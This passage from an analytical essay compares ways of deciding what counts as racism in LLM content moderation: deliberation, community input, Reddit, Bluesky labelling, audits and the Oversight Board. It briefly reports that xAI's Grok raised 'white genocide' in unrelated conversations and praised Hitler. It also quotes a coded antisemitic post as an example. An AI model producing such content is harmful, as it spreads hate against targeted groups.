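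Neither forum was about racism. Meta chose the topics and did not have to follow the results. Many users would have had strong views on its rule on hate, which Meta rewrote in January 2025. The Oversight Board called the announcement of that change hasty. OpenAI has since tried something closer to a public review of existing rules. It asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge answers on disputed topics, and published the results in August 2025. It compared their judgements with its own rulebook for models and changed some passages of the rulebook.

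The strongest objection to all these exercises is that the company decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. A company could reduce that worry by promising in advance to adopt the result or explain publicly why it had not. It would still have to decide whose votes count, because a worldwide vote on insults to Dalits, for example, would mostly consult people who have never met a Dalit.

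### Asking the people whom the posts target

Members of a targeted group know things that the general public doesn't. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to give an LLM some of that knowledge in Bangladesh, where most people are Bengali Muslims. They recruited 11 Hindus and 11 Chakma, an Indigenous people mostly from the hills in the south-east. For about a month in late 2024, the participants used private Facebook and WhatsApp groups to share remarks they found hurtful but that acquaintances or moderators had dismissed as harmless. They explained what was wrong with each remark, drawing on scripture, human rights documents and their own lives. This produced 132 examples, 79 about Indigenous people and 53 about Hindus.

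When someone submits a text, Mod-Guide searches this collection for related passages and gives them to OpenAI's GPT-4 along with its instructions. GPT-4 then explains how the text might hurt people and suggests gentler wording. The tool advises writers rather than removing their posts, but a platform could supply the same material to a filter.

One text mocked people who want the army to leave the hills, telling them "you don't even know that you don't know much". On its own, GPT-4 identified nothing insensitive in it. When given the community's explanations, it labelled the text dismissive and suggested a more open discussion. Two community experts each reviewed answers on ten texts. The expert on Indigenous rights thought the second answer about this text was more accurate. The Hindu expert found GPT-4's own answers mostly correct but shallow. GPT-4 missed a vulgar sexual insult to Indigenous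 women in another text, both with and without the explanations.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. The researchers asked about texts from the collection itself, so the system could look up the community's explanation of the text it was judging. They did not test how often it would object to harmless posts. That error rate matters a great deal for a filter, because the army's presence in the hills is a political question. Deleting a post about it would silence one side of a public debate, which does more harm than advising the writer to be politer.

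Fifteen people from majority and minority groups compared answers that GPT-4 wrote in five roles, including a teacher, a judge and a protector of minorities. Three of them had also taken part in an earlier stage of the study. Bengali and Indigenous participants tended to prefer different roles, while Hindus and Muslims did not detectably differ, but such a small sample provides only weak evidence. The comparison also doesn't show that the community's material made the advice more useful, because participants were choosing between roles.

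Members of a community can disagree about what is prejudiced against it. One text in the collection said that Hindus should not worship idols. The Hindu expert said some schools of Hinduism agree, but he still thought it insensitive as a general criticism from outside. A Hindu reformer could write the same sentence, and a filter trained to flag it would favor one side of a religious argument among Hindus. Das and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and earlier studies, and none of the eight researchers is Chakma. Most of their Hindu participants came from disadvantaged castes, which they saw as a counterweight to upper-caste readings of the religion. That is a reasonable choice, but a panel of Brahmins might have produced a different collection.

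The researchers recognise that their tool could make minorities look more uniform than they are, and want communities to be able to revise it. Revising it is fairly easy, because people can dispute an explanation in the collection and delete it without retraining the model. The collection can also contain contradictory explanations, whereas engineers who keep one label per post have to choose between them. But people from small minorities would have to do the revising repeatedly, and much of that work consists of reading insults aimed at them.

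### Letting communities and users choose

All the options so far set one standard for everyone who uses the filter. Reddit instead lets the volunteer moderators of each forum, called a subreddit, add their own rules to the site-wide ones. Since 2019, the moderators of r/BlackPeopleTwitter have limited some discussions to users who have shown that they are Black, for instance with a photo of a forearm, and to others the moderators approve. A forum like this can let insiders use words that it forbids to outsiders. Few people would want Meta to require such photos from its three billion users, but joining a small forum is voluntary.

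Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits and found that nearly all of them shared a few norms, including one against racist and homophobic abuse. This suggests that communities with their own rules can disagree about milder posts while enforcing much the same minimum standard.

But some communities exist to be racist. Reddit banned several of these in 2015. In another study, Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that many of their members then left the site, and that those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech than before. The other subreddits they moved to saw no significant increase in hate speech. The study can't show what the people who left said elsewhere. Still, it is good evidence that a central ban can reduce hate speech that local moderators allow. Ordinary users also can't vote a bad moderator out, though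 they can start a rival forum.

Meta has given users a different role through Community Notes, which lets them write short notes that add context to a post. Meta publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that the Board warned in March against introducing the system everywhere at once, because it saw a risk of real harm in conflict zones, under repressive governments and in countries approaching elections. Racist posts pose a further problem, because a note on the crime post from earlier would appear only if people on both sides of the argument about race found it helpful, and the post would stay up either way.

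The social network Bluesky goes furthest towards individual choice. Since March 2024 anyone has been able to run a labelling service, which attaches labels such as "racist" or "spoiler" to other people's posts. Users subscribe to the services they trust and decide whether each label should hide a post, add a warning or do nothing. Blacksky, a group Rudy Fraser founded for Black users, runs its own moderation service. Bluesky's arrangement is an example of "middleware", independent software that filters or ranks what a platform's users see. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed middleware in 2020 to weaken large platforms' power over public debate.

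Middleware has a serious advantage over every other option because people don't have to agree on what racism is. A user who accepts "prejudice plus power" can subscribe to a service that ignores insults to white people, while her neighbour can subscribe to one that hides insults to any race. Either can switch if they change their mind. LLMs that can apply a written policy make this much more practical, since a small group could run a service without training its own classifier.

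The main objection to letting readers filter for themselves is that hiding a post from one reader does not protect its target from the other readers. Suppose someone writes, "Black people are thieves by nature. Don't rent to them." A Black tenant who hides the post is spared the insult, but her landlord may still read it. If he then turns her down, she may be worse off for having hidden it, because she won't know why. Waldron's argument for hate speech laws concerned this kind of harm, which doesn't depend on whether the victim reads the words.

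Middleware will reduce the post's reach if many users subscribe to a service that hides it, but landlords inclined to agree with the post are the least likely to subscribe. Supporters of middleware can better argue that posts do harm in different ways. When strangers fill a woman's replies with slurs, much of the harm comes from her having to read them, so a filter on her account helps a lot. The maths post is also mostly a problem for people who find it tiresome. User choice therefore seems a good way to handle slights and borderline jokes, but not posts that urge other people to discriminate or attack. Bluesky's practice fits this, since its staff can still remove posts and accounts for everyone.

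Daphne Keller, an American expert on platform law, has pointed out that labelling costs money and that it isn't clear who would pay for it. She also notes that a user who gives an outside service access to her feed may be handing over her friends' posts without asking them. Many people also never change their settings, so whoever chooses the default filter will still choose the definition of racism for most users, even if others are available.

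### Letting outsiders check

If a company keeps the decision, it can at least let other people see what it has decided. The simplest step is to publish the policy prompt, the model's name and version, the threshold, and a record of changes. Researchers could then run the same prompt themselves.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and started to publish its prompts. When Grok praised Hitler in July, outsiders could point within hours to a recent instruction not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, and xAI deleted it. But the company later attributed the behaviour to a code change elsewhere in the system. Publishing the prompts had helped people start looking for the cause, but it hadn't given them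 the full explanation.

A published prompt also doesn't show how the model interprets it, so an audit is a useful addition. An auditor with access to the working filter could submit pairs of posts that differ only in the group they attack, to test whether a supposedly symmetric rule is applied symmetrically. The auditor could keep the test posts secret so the company couldn't prepare for them, and could check sensitive material that the company has reason not to publish, such as lists of disguised spellings. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year, although an auditing firm that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. An audit also can't show that the company chose the right definition of racial prejudice.

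The Oversight Board's current research on LLM moderation is the most ambitious outside review so far. In its call for evidence of 1 October 2026, the Board asked the public how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, and how companies should explain decisions, handle appeals and let others test their systems. It also asked about images, video, audio and languages with little training data. The question about languages matters because Meta says its new models can work in almost every language people use online, as Aswad and colleagues noted in March, and few outsiders could check that claim.

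The Board will also draw on its confidential early access to Meta's system, which is valuable because independent researchers can usually test a filter only from outside. But readers will have to trust the Board's account of things they can't see, and no company will have to follow the advice. The published questions are almost entirely about how to enforce rules well, and none is about who should write them. By early December the Board had not published its final report.

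One group that answered, CyberWell, is a nonprofit that campaigns for platforms to enforce and improve their rules against antisemitism. It argues in its submission that LLMs need context to recognise coded hatred. One example is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" followed by a juice box emoji, which some users substitute for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A filter without that context could easily miss the meaning. CyberWell also complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings, and asks how well LLMs will judge usernames and audio as well as posts.

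CyberWell's staff study the material closely, and their observations are useful. But CyberWell is an advocacy group, and it selected examples that support stricter enforcement. The examples show that a kind of abuse exists, but not how common it is or how many harmless posts a stricter filter would remove. A group representing people whose posts were wrongly deleted would send different examples. The Board needs both kinds, and small communities without paid staff are the least likely to send any.

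Outside review also depends on someone inside the company being able to correct mistakes. Meta employees told the Guardian that some moderation teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and that users now find it harder to get wrongful removals fixed, according to Harrison Dupré. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a Financial Times report that the move to LLMs should save Meta billions a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the reason and cites quality instead. Every alternative in this table would reduce that saving or rely on unpaid volunteers.

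| Option | Who chooses the standard | Who can appeal | What is visible | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen jury | The operator who fills the seats | Nobody, unless the operator adds an appeal | The jury's make-up and predicted votes, if the operator publishes them | Many labels, and sensitive data about annotators |
| Public deliberation | Participants vote, but the organisers set the questions and the company decides what to adopt | Usually nobody, once the vote is over | The proposals and results, if published | Recruiting and informing a large sample, and time |
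| Affected communities | The people recruited, and whoever recruits them | Members who dispute an explanation, if the operator lets them | The explanations behind the advice | Repeated, often painful work by small groups |
| Local rules (Reddit) | Volunteer moderators, within the site's rules | Users, to the same moderators | The local rules, but not always the reasons for a removal | Unpaid work, and little protection where moderators tolerate abuse |
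| User-chosen labels (Bluesky) | Each user, from the services on offer | The post's author, to the labelling service | The label and who applied it | Running the services; other readers still see the post |
| Published prompt and audit | The company | Users, through the company's ordinary process | The written rule and the audit's findings | Auditors' fees, and some help to people who want to evade the filter |
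| Oversight Board | The company, with advice from the Board | Users of Meta's platforms, in the few cases the Board accepts | The Board's decisions, but not what it learns in confidence | Millions of dollars a year, and months of delay |
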